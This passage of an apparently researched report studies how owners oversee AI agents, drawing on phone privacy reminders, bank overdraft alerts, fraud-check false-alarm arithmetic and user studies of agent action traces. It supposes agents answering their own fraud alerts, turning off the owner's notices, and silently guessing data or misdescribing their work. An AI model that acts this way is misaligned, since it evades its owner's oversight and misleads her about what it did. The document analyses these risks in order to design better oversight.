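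About three quarters of the speaker owners had no concerns about others in the household reviewing their interactions. A quarter would be uncomfortable, one of them because of Christmas presents ordered for the children. Discomfort is probably more common among other residents, because the survey included only people who controlled the device. Although 71.6% believed that nobody else in the household could see the recordings, up to 27.6% of all participants may have been wrong, since they believed this while someone else at home had the app or a linked account.

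Separate accounts solve part of the problem. Google's speakers can recognize different voices and save each person's history to their own account, but anything said by an unrecognized voice, including a guest's, goes to the account of whoever set up the feature first. Only one participant in the survey mentioned using this feature. In 2019, Geeng and Roesner studied tensions between people who share a smart home, and newer devices give such households more to disagree about. A thermostat's log might reveal that somebody was awake at 3 a.m. A camera summary can report who came home, and Google's cameras can describe sounds such as screaming and crying. If a speaker reads out the Home Brief to anyone who asks, a visitor could hear it.

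The same answer can therefore help one resident and expose another. "Anna turned the heating up from her phone at 2:58 a.m." is the most complete explanation of the noise, but Anna might not want the others to see it. "Someone in the home turned it up" would be enough to rule out a fault. Similarly, a shared agent could show everyone that the grocery budget is $40 lower this week, but show only the buyer that the money went on a birthday present.

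Other residents could also have a say in what the device keeps. Owners seem willing to protect them, as survey participants were more concerned about recordings of children and guests than about their own. Malkin and colleagues suggest testing whether people would choose more careful settings when choosing for someone else. But a parent's or partner's good intentions offer little protection in homes where one person is watching another, so residents would need a way to see and limit the record without going through the account holder.

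Deleting old entries automatically would protect everyone in the home. In the survey, 77.8% said they would probably turn on such a feature, and people who wanted a fixed limit chose a median of 28 days. Households would lose little by deleting voice recordings, because hardly anyone goes back to them. But if an agent spends money and its history is erased after 28 days, the household would have no record to check when an unfamiliar charge appears on the next quarterly bill. The household could keep the amount, date and seller for longer than the conversation that led to the purchase.

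## Phone location reports, bank alerts and fraud checks

Few residents open the activity histories on their thermostats and speakers, so a company that wants people to know what its software has done has to send them a message. Researchers have tested such messages on phones, where apps collect location in the background, and at banks, where an account can run up charges while its holder isn't paying attention. In both cases, they could count how many people acted after receiving one.

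### "Your location has been shared 5,398 times"

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports a study that followed 23 Android users for 22 days on their own phones. In the first week, the researchers' software only recorded which kinds of personal data each app used. In the second week, participants also got a permission manager that let them block an app's access to a particular kind of data. For the last eight days, the phone also showed one full-screen message a day at a random time between 11 am and 8 pm.

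Each message covered location, contacts, the calendar or call logs. It stated how many apps had used that data and how many times in total, and named three of the apps. One button opened the permission manager, another opened a detailed list, and a third left the settings unchanged.

The permission manager was useful even without the messages. In the week before they began, 15 of the 23 participants used it to withdraw 272 permissions. But while 39% of participants opened the manager on day 10 of the study, only 4% did four days later. In response to the messages, 21 participants reopened it at least once, and 14 withdrew more permissions within ten minutes of a message. Over the eight days of messages, participants withdrew another 122 permissions and restored only six.

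All eight interviewees said the numbers caught their attention. One man, whose message reported 4,182 uses of his data, said it felt like "being followed by my own phone". He deleted a weather app because he saw no reason for it to check a city dweller's location thousands of times in a few days. Similarly, an owner who has given an agent a standing permission knows what she allowed but not how often the agent has used it.

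Many of the messages came at a bad time. Participants ignored a third of the 125 messages and answered another quarter by choosing to keep sharing. One woman said she chose this only because she was at work, and another participant was out running when a message about the running app arrived. Only 17 messages led directly to a change, although a person may need to make only one change for each kind of data.

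People also responded less often to a second message about the same kind of data, sent four days after the first. They opened the permission manager after 23 of 41 first messages and 11 of 41 second ones. They may have become used to the messages, or they may have had nothing left to change. The second message also counted only four days of use instead of two weeks or more, and people were more likely to open the manager when the count was high. The study was too short to show whether monthly messages would still work after a year. It also had no comparison group, so some participants might have returned to the manager without any message.

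### Reminders and dashboards on ordinary phones

Apple added a similar message to the iPhone in 2019 with iOS 13. The phone periodically shows its owner a map of where an app has tracked her in the background and prompts her to choose whether to keep allowing it, according to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020).

Background tracking then fell sharply. MarTech's *There’s been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data* reports an analysis of two billion location records, all from one British app publisher. In PhoneArena's *New feature has dropped the collection of iOS users' location data*, the head of Teemo, a company that collects such data, says nearly everyone used to allow background tracking and the share is now often below 50%. These are industry figures, and the reminder may not explain the whole decline. Hoffman, the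 editor of How-To Geek, points out that iOS 13 also made background access more complicated to turn on, so part of the decline may come from people who never gave permission.

Hoffman also says the reminders are a nuisance for users of Tile, which makes small trackers for finding lost keys. Tile's app needs background location to work. Its users get the same reminders as everyone else and can't turn them off, even though every reminder is a false alarm for someone who wants the tracking.

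Phone and internet companies also offer privacy dashboards, which people have to open themselves. Google's My Activity, launched in 2016, lists a person's searches, videos and locations. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), 153 people answered questions about Google's data collection before and after looking at their own page. Seeing it made them less concerned about the collection and more convinced of its benefits, but the researchers doubt that such dashboards help people in general to increase their privacy. An agent's activity feed could reassure its owner in the same way. That would be fine if the agent were behaving well, but a feed that left out the $4 overspend would be just as reassuring.

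People find some details in Apple's App Privacy Report easier to use than others. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency or Information Overload?*, interviewed 20 iPhone owners as they explored their own reports. The reports list which apps used the camera, microphone, location or contacts, and when. The participants understood this easily and knew how to withdraw a permission. The reports also list the internet domains that each app contacted, and almost everyone found some of this confusing. People didn't know why there were so many domains or what contacting one meant. Some wanted to block a particular domain, which the phone does not let them do. Wu and colleagues recommend stating why an app contacted each domain.

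The report is off by default and keeps only the past seven days, so someone who turns it on because an app has made her suspicious will find nothing about the events that worried her. To avoid this, an agent's record would have to start the day she sets up the agent.

### Annual summaries and text alerts from banks

Many customers of British banks pay overdraft charges they could have avoided, and the banks have tried both yearly reports and immediate alerts to address this. An arranged overdraft lets a customer borrow up to an agreed limit when the account is empty. An unarranged overdraft begins when a payment takes the account past that limit, or below zero if the customer has no arrangement, and usually costs much more. If the bank refuses the payment instead, it typically charges an unpaid-item fee.

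After an official study of the market in 2008, the major banks agreed to send customers an annual summary of their account. *Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) tested the effect of these summaries for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. Customers got their first summaries at different times, depending on when they had opened their accounts, so the researchers could compare those who had one with those still waiting. They used the records of 500,000 customers at one bank and combined figures from another. The summaries had no effect on overdraft charges, balances or switching to another bank. In an earlier survey, only 26% of respondents said they had received one, though an estimated 58% of account holders had.

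Hunt and colleagues also studied customers who had signed up for text alerts or a banking app. Those customers paid less in charges afterwards, but people who sign up for alerts may be trying to manage their money anyway. Later FCA research avoided this problem by studying customers whose banks enrolled them automatically. Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018), in *Sending out an SMS*, measured the effects of automatic enrolment at two banks. Adams, Grubb and colleagues (2018), in *Time to act*, then ran randomized trials with more than a million customers of two banks.

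The trials compared just-in-time alerts with early-warning alerts. Customers got a just-in-time alert when they went into overdraft or a payment was about to fail. For unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items, this alert gave a deadline for paying in money to avoid the charge. Customers got an early-warning alert, which gave no deadline, when their balance fell below a level such as £100.

| Message | How customers came to get it | Change in charges | Study |
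|---|---|---|---|
| Annual summary | Banks sent it to everyone | None | Hunt and colleagues |
| Text alerts | Signed up | 6% lower | Hunt and colleagues |
| Banking app | Signed up | 8% lower | Hunt and colleagues |
| Text alerts and app | Signed up | 24% lower | Hunt and colleagues |
| Just-in-time alert, unarranged overdraft or unpaid item | Automatic enrollment | 21–25% lower | Caflisch and colleagues |
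| The same alerts | Automatic enrollment, randomized | 13–18% lower | Adams and colleagues |
| Just-in-time alert, arranged overdraft | Automatic enrollment, randomized | 3–8% lower | Adams and colleagues |
| Early warning of a low balance | Automatic enrollment, randomized | Little or none | Adams and colleagues |

*Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this research, puts the reductions at 17–19% for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items and 4–8% for arranged overdrafts. It estimates that just-in-time alerts would save British customers £170 million to £240 million a year. Early warnings had no statistically significant added effect, but the data don't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

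Customers could benefit from alerts without understanding their bank's charges. When interviewers asked what a day in an unarranged overdraft would cost, between 2% and 11% of customers answered correctly, depending on the trial. Those who acted on an alert most often moved money from savings, which they could do without knowing the fee. Caflisch and colleagues found that alerts helped customers who rarely paid charges avoid as much as half of them, but those who paid the most still incurred the majority. Some of the heaviest overdraft users probably had no savings to move.

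Only 3–8% of customers had signed up for the alerts on their own, but 90–99% of those in the trials kept whatever setting the bank had chosen. At the bank where customers could refuse by replying "NO" to a text, 7–10% opted out, compared with about 1% at the bank where they had to change their settings. An agent's developer should therefore turn important alerts on by default and make them easy to refuse.

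Alerts can also change how much risk people take. Customers who signed up for text alerts kept 24% less money in their current accounts, probably because they needed a smaller cushion. This is sensible when the account pays little interest, but it makes missing an alert riskier. An owner who relies on her agent's alerts might similarly raise its spending limit.

### Why a timely message can work when a summary doesn't

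Hunt and colleagues think the annual summaries failed because they were infrequent, badly timed and implied no clear action. A customer who reads in March that she paid £60 in charges last year can't get the money back and may not know what to do differently. If she hears in the morning that her rent payment will fail unless she pays in £40 by the afternoon, she knows what to do and can do it from her phone.

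The results support this explanation. In the randomized trials, the number of unarranged overdrafts that lasted past the one-day grace period fell by 8%, partly because more of them ended within a day. Some customers therefore still ran out of money but fixed it before the charge applied. Alerts and an app together also reduced charges by more than the sum of their separate effects, though this figure comes from people who chose to sign up. These customers could transfer money in the app as soon as a text alerted them.

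Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a clear privacy notice could lose its effect when just 15 seconds passed between the notice and the related choice.

The phone messages show that summaries can work too, since each early message covered two weeks or more of data use. But unlike the bank's annual summary, they concerned a permission still in force and had a button that led straight to the setting. The number in the messages was also a surprise, whereas a customer may already know roughly what she pays her bank.

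An agent's owner needs both kinds of message. For the grocery order, an alert on Thursday evening could read "$154 including delivery, $4 over your limit. You can change the order until midnight." This would let her correct that order. A monthly message could report that delivery fees had taken three of the last four orders over $150, and offer to count these fees toward the limit from now on, which would let her correct the instruction behind all the orders.

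### What card-fraud checks compare

A bank can detect an overdraft by subtraction, but detecting an action the customer did not want is much harder. Card companies have long had to do this to find stolen cards among millions of ordinary payments. Their software compares each payment with the customer's past spending and with patterns from earlier frauds, and can take into account the amount, the kind of shop, the country, the time of day and the device. If the resulting score is above a threshold, the company can block the payment or text the customer to ask whether she made it.

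She can usually answer from memory, because she knows whether she has just bought shoes in Lyon. If she says yes, the company learns that the alarm was false and can let the payment through. If she says no, it can cancel the card before the thief uses it again. Either answer also helps the company improve the software.

Besides taking time to answer, a false alarm can block a payment, which might leave a traveler without a hotel room and lose the shop a sale. After a few false alarms, a customer may switch to another company's card. Card companies therefore have their own reason to avoid false alarms. They also have a reason to catch fraud, because they often bear the loss where the law protects the customer. An agent's developer may have less at stake, because the owner spends time dealing with false alarms and pays for many of the agent's mistakes.

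Fraud checks would also work less well on an agent's actions. The owner didn't make the purchases herself, so the company would learn little by asking, "Did you make this payment?" It would have to ask whether she wanted the purchase, and she might need to see the price, the seller and the instruction the agent was following before she could answer.

Checking for unusual actions is also an unreliable way to find unwanted ones. Software that compares actions with the past would flag a first payment to a new dentist, even if the owner had asked for it, but miss the $154 grocery order because it looks like every other Thursday order. If the agent makes the same mistake each week, the mistake becomes part of the normal pattern. To catch it, the software would have to compare the order with what the owner said, as the automatic reviewer did in Yan's experiment.

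An agent that can read and send its owner's texts might also answer the alert itself. It might reply "yes" to the card company's question because it did make the payment. Alerts about an agent therefore need to reach the owner through a channel that the agent can't read or answer.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a busy agent takes 6,000 actions a month, about 200 a day, and 3 of them are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send the owner roughly two alerts a day, and only about 1 in 23 alerts would be for a harmful action.

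The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

b is the base rate (0.05%), c is the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. The table shows how the result changes with c and f.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts a month | False alarms a month | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
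| 90% | 1% | 2.7 | 60 | 1 in 23 |
| 100% | 1% | 3 | 60 | 1 in 21 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 6 | Nearly 1 in 3 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 6 | About 1 in 4 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the alerts more believable, but catching every harmful action would hardly help. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless action in 2,200. At auto mode's published error rates, about 1 alert in 11 would be real.

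If the agent became safer, each alert would be less likely to be real. If it took only one harmful action a month, the first detector in the table would still raise about 60 false alarms, and 1 alert in 68 would be real.

Adams and colleagues faced the same problem with real bank accounts when they had to decide how low a balance should trigger an early warning. They checked past transactions to see how each level would have performed. These are the results for one of the two banks they examined:

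| Warning level | Overdrafts with a prior warning | Warnings followed by an overdraft | Average time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No arranged overdraft** | | | |
| £50 | 80% | 15% | 1.4 days |
| £100 | 88% | 12% | 2.1 days |
| £150 | 91% | 11% | 2.6 days |
| **Arranged overdraft** | | | |
| £50 | 58% | 61% | 0.6 days |
| £100 | 71% | 51% | 1.2 days |
| £150 | 78% | 44% | 1.7 days |

A higher warning level catches more overdrafts and leaves more time to act, but more of the warnings are false alarms. A £100 warning was right about half the time for customers with an arranged overdraft and about one time in eight for those without one, probably because they went overdrawn less often.

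False alarms may be one reason the early warnings had so little effect in the trials. But those warnings also gave no deadline, and the customers were already getting just-in-time alerts about unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items, so the trials can't show which mattered most.

### Setting the threshold

Making a detector less sensitive usually reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more harmful actions. The right balance depends partly on how much harm an alert could prevent. Suppose an owner values the time it takes to read an alert at 50 cents. If 1 alert in 23 is real, she spends $11.50 worth of time for each real one, so the alerts are worthwhile only if acting on a real one saves her more than that on average. This rules out alerts about a possible $4 overspend on groceries, but not about a $400 hotel booking that she can still cancel. The software should therefore need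 much less evidence to send an alert about the hotel than about the groceries.

False alarms also make the owner less likely to read the next alert. Suppose she acts on half of the real alerts when she gets 63 alerts a month, but on 90% of them when she gets 8. The detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of the rest would then let her stop about 1.4 harmful actions a month. The less sensitive detector, which catches 60% and flags 0.1% of the rest, would let her stop about 1.6. These response rates are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones and choose the threshold at which owners stop the most harm, rather than the one at which the software detects the most.

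### Grouping notices

An owner's phone may already deliver more than 60 notifications a day before an agent adds any, according to an estimate cited in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether people would feel better if they received notifications in groups. For two weeks, 237 smartphone users in India received their notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or not at all. Those who got them three times a day, at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and became more anxious about missing something.

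Turning notifications off worked no better in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a randomized trial with 205 people. After a week without notifications, participants spent as much time on their phones and checked them as often as before, and they worried more about missing out. An owner who turns off her agent's notifications may therefore keep opening the app to check for problems.

Neither trial involved an agent, and Fitz and colleagues excluded the 31% of participants who did not complete most of their surveys. Still, grouping makes sense for routine updates. An agent that takes 200 actions a day could report them in one or two short messages, with the unusual ones at the top.

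But grouped notices have to arrive while the owner can still act. If the agent orders groceries at 7 pm and the supermarket accepts changes until midnight, a message at 9 pm is early enough. For Robb's keyboard, the same schedule would have been nearly useless, because the buyer arrived about 15 minutes later. The software should send a notice immediately if the next group would come too late, so it needs the deadline for each action. If the agent can't find one, it would be safer to assume there is little time.

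### Actions that always deserve a notice

An agent's software should notify the owner of some actions without first estimating whether anything is wrong. Adams and colleagues write that a just-in-time alert is "never a false alarm", because it reports something that has happened or is about to happen. The software can send such alerts for actions that are easy to identify, such as giving out the owner's home address, arranging for someone to visit, paying a person for the first time or permanently deleting files. The owner may still find some of these alerts unnecessary.

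The list has to stay short. If 10 of the 6,000 actions in a month are on it, the owner will get about one notice every three days. If it includes every email and purchase, it will bring back the problem that alerts were supposed to solve. People seem to tolerate alerts that are relevant and infrequent. Between 86% and 91% of the bank customers surveyed thought the number they got was about right, and no more than 5% said they got too many.

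Some owners will need exceptions. A person who sells furniture every week may not want a notice each time the agent gives a buyer her address, just as Tile's users don't want repeated questions about tracking. She could turn off that kind of notice, but almost everyone will keep the developer's initial settings. At most 0.5% of the bank customers whom the trials enrolled in low-balance alerts changed the balance that triggered them.

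Changes to the alert settings should also trigger an alert. An agent that can change its owner's settings might turn off a notice because she once complained about being interrupted. The software should notify her of that change through a channel the agent doesn't control, and let her reverse it from the same message.

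## Finding errors in an agent's record of its steps

An owner can learn from an alert that her agent has finished a task, but not whether it did the task correctly. To check, she can read the action trace, the step-by-step record that many agents keep. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often miss an agent's mistakes when they read these records, even when they work in technology and a researcher has asked them to check.

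*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes it as an open-source prototype for research on human oversight. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

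Magentic-UI shows users about as much information as any consumer product does. One side of the screen lists the plan, every action and short summaries of groups of actions. The other side shows the browser live, and clicking on an action brings up the matching screenshot. A final answer appears at the end.

### Wrong results that looked finished

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, since people usually want to do something else while an agent works. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent.

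| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent usually did not scroll down to the recipes |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | Most often, the agent guessed a ticket price |

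Only one recipe list was fully correct, though the researchers counted four others as acceptable. One participant noticed that their list had five of the six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Five recipes might be enough for an owner who is planning a dinner but not for one who wants a complete collection.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only if the answer seemed odd. Checking this way saves time but misses mistakes that leave the answer looking normal. Others had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

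### Where the aquarium answer goes wrong

The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and visits four times a year. The calculation is simple:

savings = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the 5-year-old + ticket for the 2-year-old) − cost of the passes

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The result also depended on the day of the visit, because the aquarium's prices vary. Three participants noticed this, and one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Ticking a box on the ticket page for Washington State residents also changed the result. The agent left it empty, and only two participants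 noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the 2-year-old gets in free and the passes cost $300. The agent guesses that the 5-year-old's ticket costs $30, but it actually costs $24.

| What the calculation assumes | Savings |
|---|---|
| The agent's guess of $30 for the 5-year-old | $140 |
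| The real price of $24 | $116 |
| The real price, with $5 off each paid ticket for residents | $56 |
| The real price, plus $6 for each paid ticket on weekends | $188 |

The agent would take almost the same steps to reach any of these answers. It would open the website, look up the prices, and multiply and subtract correctly every time. A careful reader might find the guess in one sentence of a long record. The empty box is harder to find because the record lists the agent's actions and has no entry for a box it left alone.

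The agent took the easiest path through each website, regardless of what information it had about the family's residency. When it did the same task for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, it consistently treated the family as Washington residents. On the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently treated them as non-residents.

A list of assumptions would state these choices directly: "I estimated the youth price at $30 because I could not find it", "I used weekday prices" and "I assumed that you do not live in Washington". An owner could correct the last one without opening a screenshot.

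### Three shorter versions of the record

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited summary explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Requirements, such as setting a train ticket search to Friday, can be written down before the task begins, while assumptions usually emerge only during the work.

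Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished. They saw three answers with each summary, two wrong and one correct, and could still open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

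The ranking in the first row is less clear than it looks, because the percentages stand for 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. Each design also had its own set of questions, and some errors were easier to spot than others. One wrong answer shown with the checklist was that no gym within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, had classes before 7 am. Many people would doubt that however the screen presented it. One wrong answer shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong files of the dog genome, which hardly anyone could recognize as wrong by looking. So the study can't show how much of the difference came from the design.

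The checklist also had a drawback: participants went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. One participant felt that the context was "very torn apart", because the checklist showed which requirements the answer met but not how the agent had reached it. Each of the three designs was at least one participant's favorite and another's last choice.

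### Why a reasonable plan is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another could imagine working in a similar way. This overreliance is understandable, because people also judge each other's work by whether the method sounds sensible, often without checking the evidence.

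An agent usually has a reasonable plan whether or not its answer is right. Suppose that 30 of an agent's 100 answers are wrong, and that the plan looks reasonable for 27 of those 30 and for 67 of the 70 correct ones. Seeing a reasonable plan then lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to about 29%. Seeing a strange plan is much more informative because it raises the chance to 50%, but only six of the 100 answers have one.

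Reading the plan can therefore catch a missing step. One question called for Yellowstone hikes recommended by several people with children, and a participant correctly objected that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. The plan is far less useful when the agent includes every step but does one badly, as with the aquarium's youth price. A flowchart saves space by leaving out the details of each step, including those that would show such an error.

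Evidence on the screen could mislead people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw support for every criterion they could think of, and several did not open every screenshot when a claim had more than one. A screenshot of the aquarium's ticket page is evidence of the adult price, but it can make the whole calculation look better supported than it is.

### Faster checking and more confidence

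The third study combined the most popular features in one interface. It kept the full trace and added highlighted passages, links to the original websites and a checklist whose items each led to the relevant step. Each requirement was now marked as met, unknown or contradicted.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

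The researchers report effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | Original display | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
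| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the original. The new display did not help them catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the original and none with the new one.

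A study of twelve people can establish very little about such differences. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit, and the interval for time includes zero. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 1,700 judgments with each display to reliably detect a true difference of four percentage points. Of the three intervals, only the one for confidence excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. The confidence result compares 11 accepted errors with 11 others, and some of these 22 must have come from the same people. The researchers also calculated several intervals, so one of them could exclude zero by chance.

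In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested software that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and opens them with the filters and search terms the agent used. The user can then correct a setting on the page itself. In one example, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user only had to change the location.

Fourteen people at a university each checked four answers with this software and four with a more ordinary display of links and steps. When they got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the new software and 168 with the other. They were correct 82% of the time with the new software and 75% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence averaged 6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.82. So two different designs made people faster and more confident without clearly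 making them more accurate.

Saving time is useful because an owner who can check a result in two minutes may do it more often. But the added confidence is a problem if it leads her to stop looking for errors too soon. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence. They prepared the checklists by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was inaccurate, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, where errors are easy to recognize, but people often missed errors in other parts of the same task.

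### Checks that could not have found the error

Some people don't realize they have checked an AI's work too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others recognized a lapse only afterwards, often because something had visibly failed. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another said that when they were very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

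The researchers then watched 36 people use an AI agent to write short computer programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

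Most of them had checked something. The table follows their work on the 71 faulty programs.

| What participants did | Programs |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something that mattered for this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. One program was supposed to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero.

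An owner can make the same mistake with a grocery order. If she asks her agent whether the order is all right, it may well tell her that it stayed within the limit. She could expose the misunderstanding by asking whether the total with delivery was under $150, but only if she already suspected the delivery fee. If the interface listed the fee among the agent's assumptions, she wouldn't have to think of it herself.

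Halfway through, participants saw which of their programs had worked. In the second half they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed, so asking owners "Are you sure?" would give a product little useful information. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. Of the 16 who caught one silent defect and missed another, 10 rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

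A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had openly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, owners could stop looking closely during a reliable agent's long stretches of success.

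### What the agent did not find or do

The agent reported that there were no gyms near Tompkins Square Park, when there were at least three. In another task, it failed to find a paintball venue near a karting track in Cologne and again answered that there was none. An owner who reads "there are none" may give up on her plan, while "I found none" might prompt her to look elsewhere.

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for this distinction. One preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs suggested unjustified confidence. Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had ignored and which alternatives it had passed over. One said they could check individual facts but not really whether the search was complete.

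An entry in an activity feed for the grocery order could include this information in a few lines:

- Ordered groceries for Friday. You paid $154, including $7 for delivery.
- Assumed that your $150 limit does not include delivery.
- Could not find your usual coffee, so bought a larger bag of another brand.
- Did not ask you before choosing the other brand.

The last line tells the owner that she has not approved the coffee and may want to change it. Listing everything the agent didn't do would be impossible, so the software should include only omissions that could change the result or the owner's decision, such as a search that found no match or a required check that the agent skipped. One participant already thought the checklist had too many requirements and expected to check only some of them.

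It is also unclear how well software could write a list of assumptions, since people prepared the ones in the experiments. An agent that takes a shortcut without considering the alternatives may not identify the shortcut as an assumption. Two participants worried about this when they saw a summary with few or no assumptions, because they could not tell whether the task had been simple or the list was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' software, which did select its evidence automatically, found 86% of the pages that mattered. If an agent answers without consulting any web page, the software shows no evidence, so the user can see that the answer has no support.

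The record often contains a sign of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, something recorded before the failure contradicted the mistake. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. Software could search the record for contradictions and put them at the top of the owner's summary, though the agents' failure to act on them suggests that finding them is harder than it sounds.

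A summary should also show the result of a task, whatever steps the agent took. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design and try out an agent for a coffee chain's website. One turned off the display of the agent's actions on the page to avoid overwhelming users, and then didn't realize that the agent had put four croissants in the cart. Another expected one item at checkout and was surprised to find four.

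These people watched the agent as it worked, but many missed quick actions such as adding an item to the cart because they had to follow the website and a column of messages at the same time. Seven paused the agent to keep up. One participant who had chosen to display as much information as possible found it produced "way too much text". A line that always showed the cart's contents would have revealed the croissants without anyone having to follow the clicks. The software should take the contents from the shop's own page, because agents' descriptions of their work can be inaccurate.

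### From technology workers to ordinary owners

All the participants in the Magentic-UI and croissant studies worked for technology companies, and those in *Looks Fine to Me* could program. Other people would probably do worse, because they are less likely to know that a website's filters can reset themselves or that an agent may fill a gap with a guess. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) says effective oversight requires knowing a system's abilities and limits and being able to observe what it does, control it and step in before a small problem becomes a serious one. It argues that companies often rely on users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources they need.

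The evidence on whether users' backgrounds affect how well they find errors is limited and mixed. Half of Zhang and colleagues' participants came from outside computing and engineering, and eight of the 14 did not use agents, yet the overall pattern resembled the one among technology workers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, knowledge of programming seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents. People who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference.

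That could favor ordinary owners handling their own affairs. The participants who judged the finished tasks were checking answers to other people's questions about mutual funds, genome files and an imaginary family. A real parent knows where she lives and which days her family goes out, so she would immediately recognize a wrong assumption about either. Several participants in the third Magentic-UI study said assumptions would be more useful to them in everyday life than in the experiment. A checklist might therefore help owners more than the accuracy figures suggest, at least for errands they understand well.

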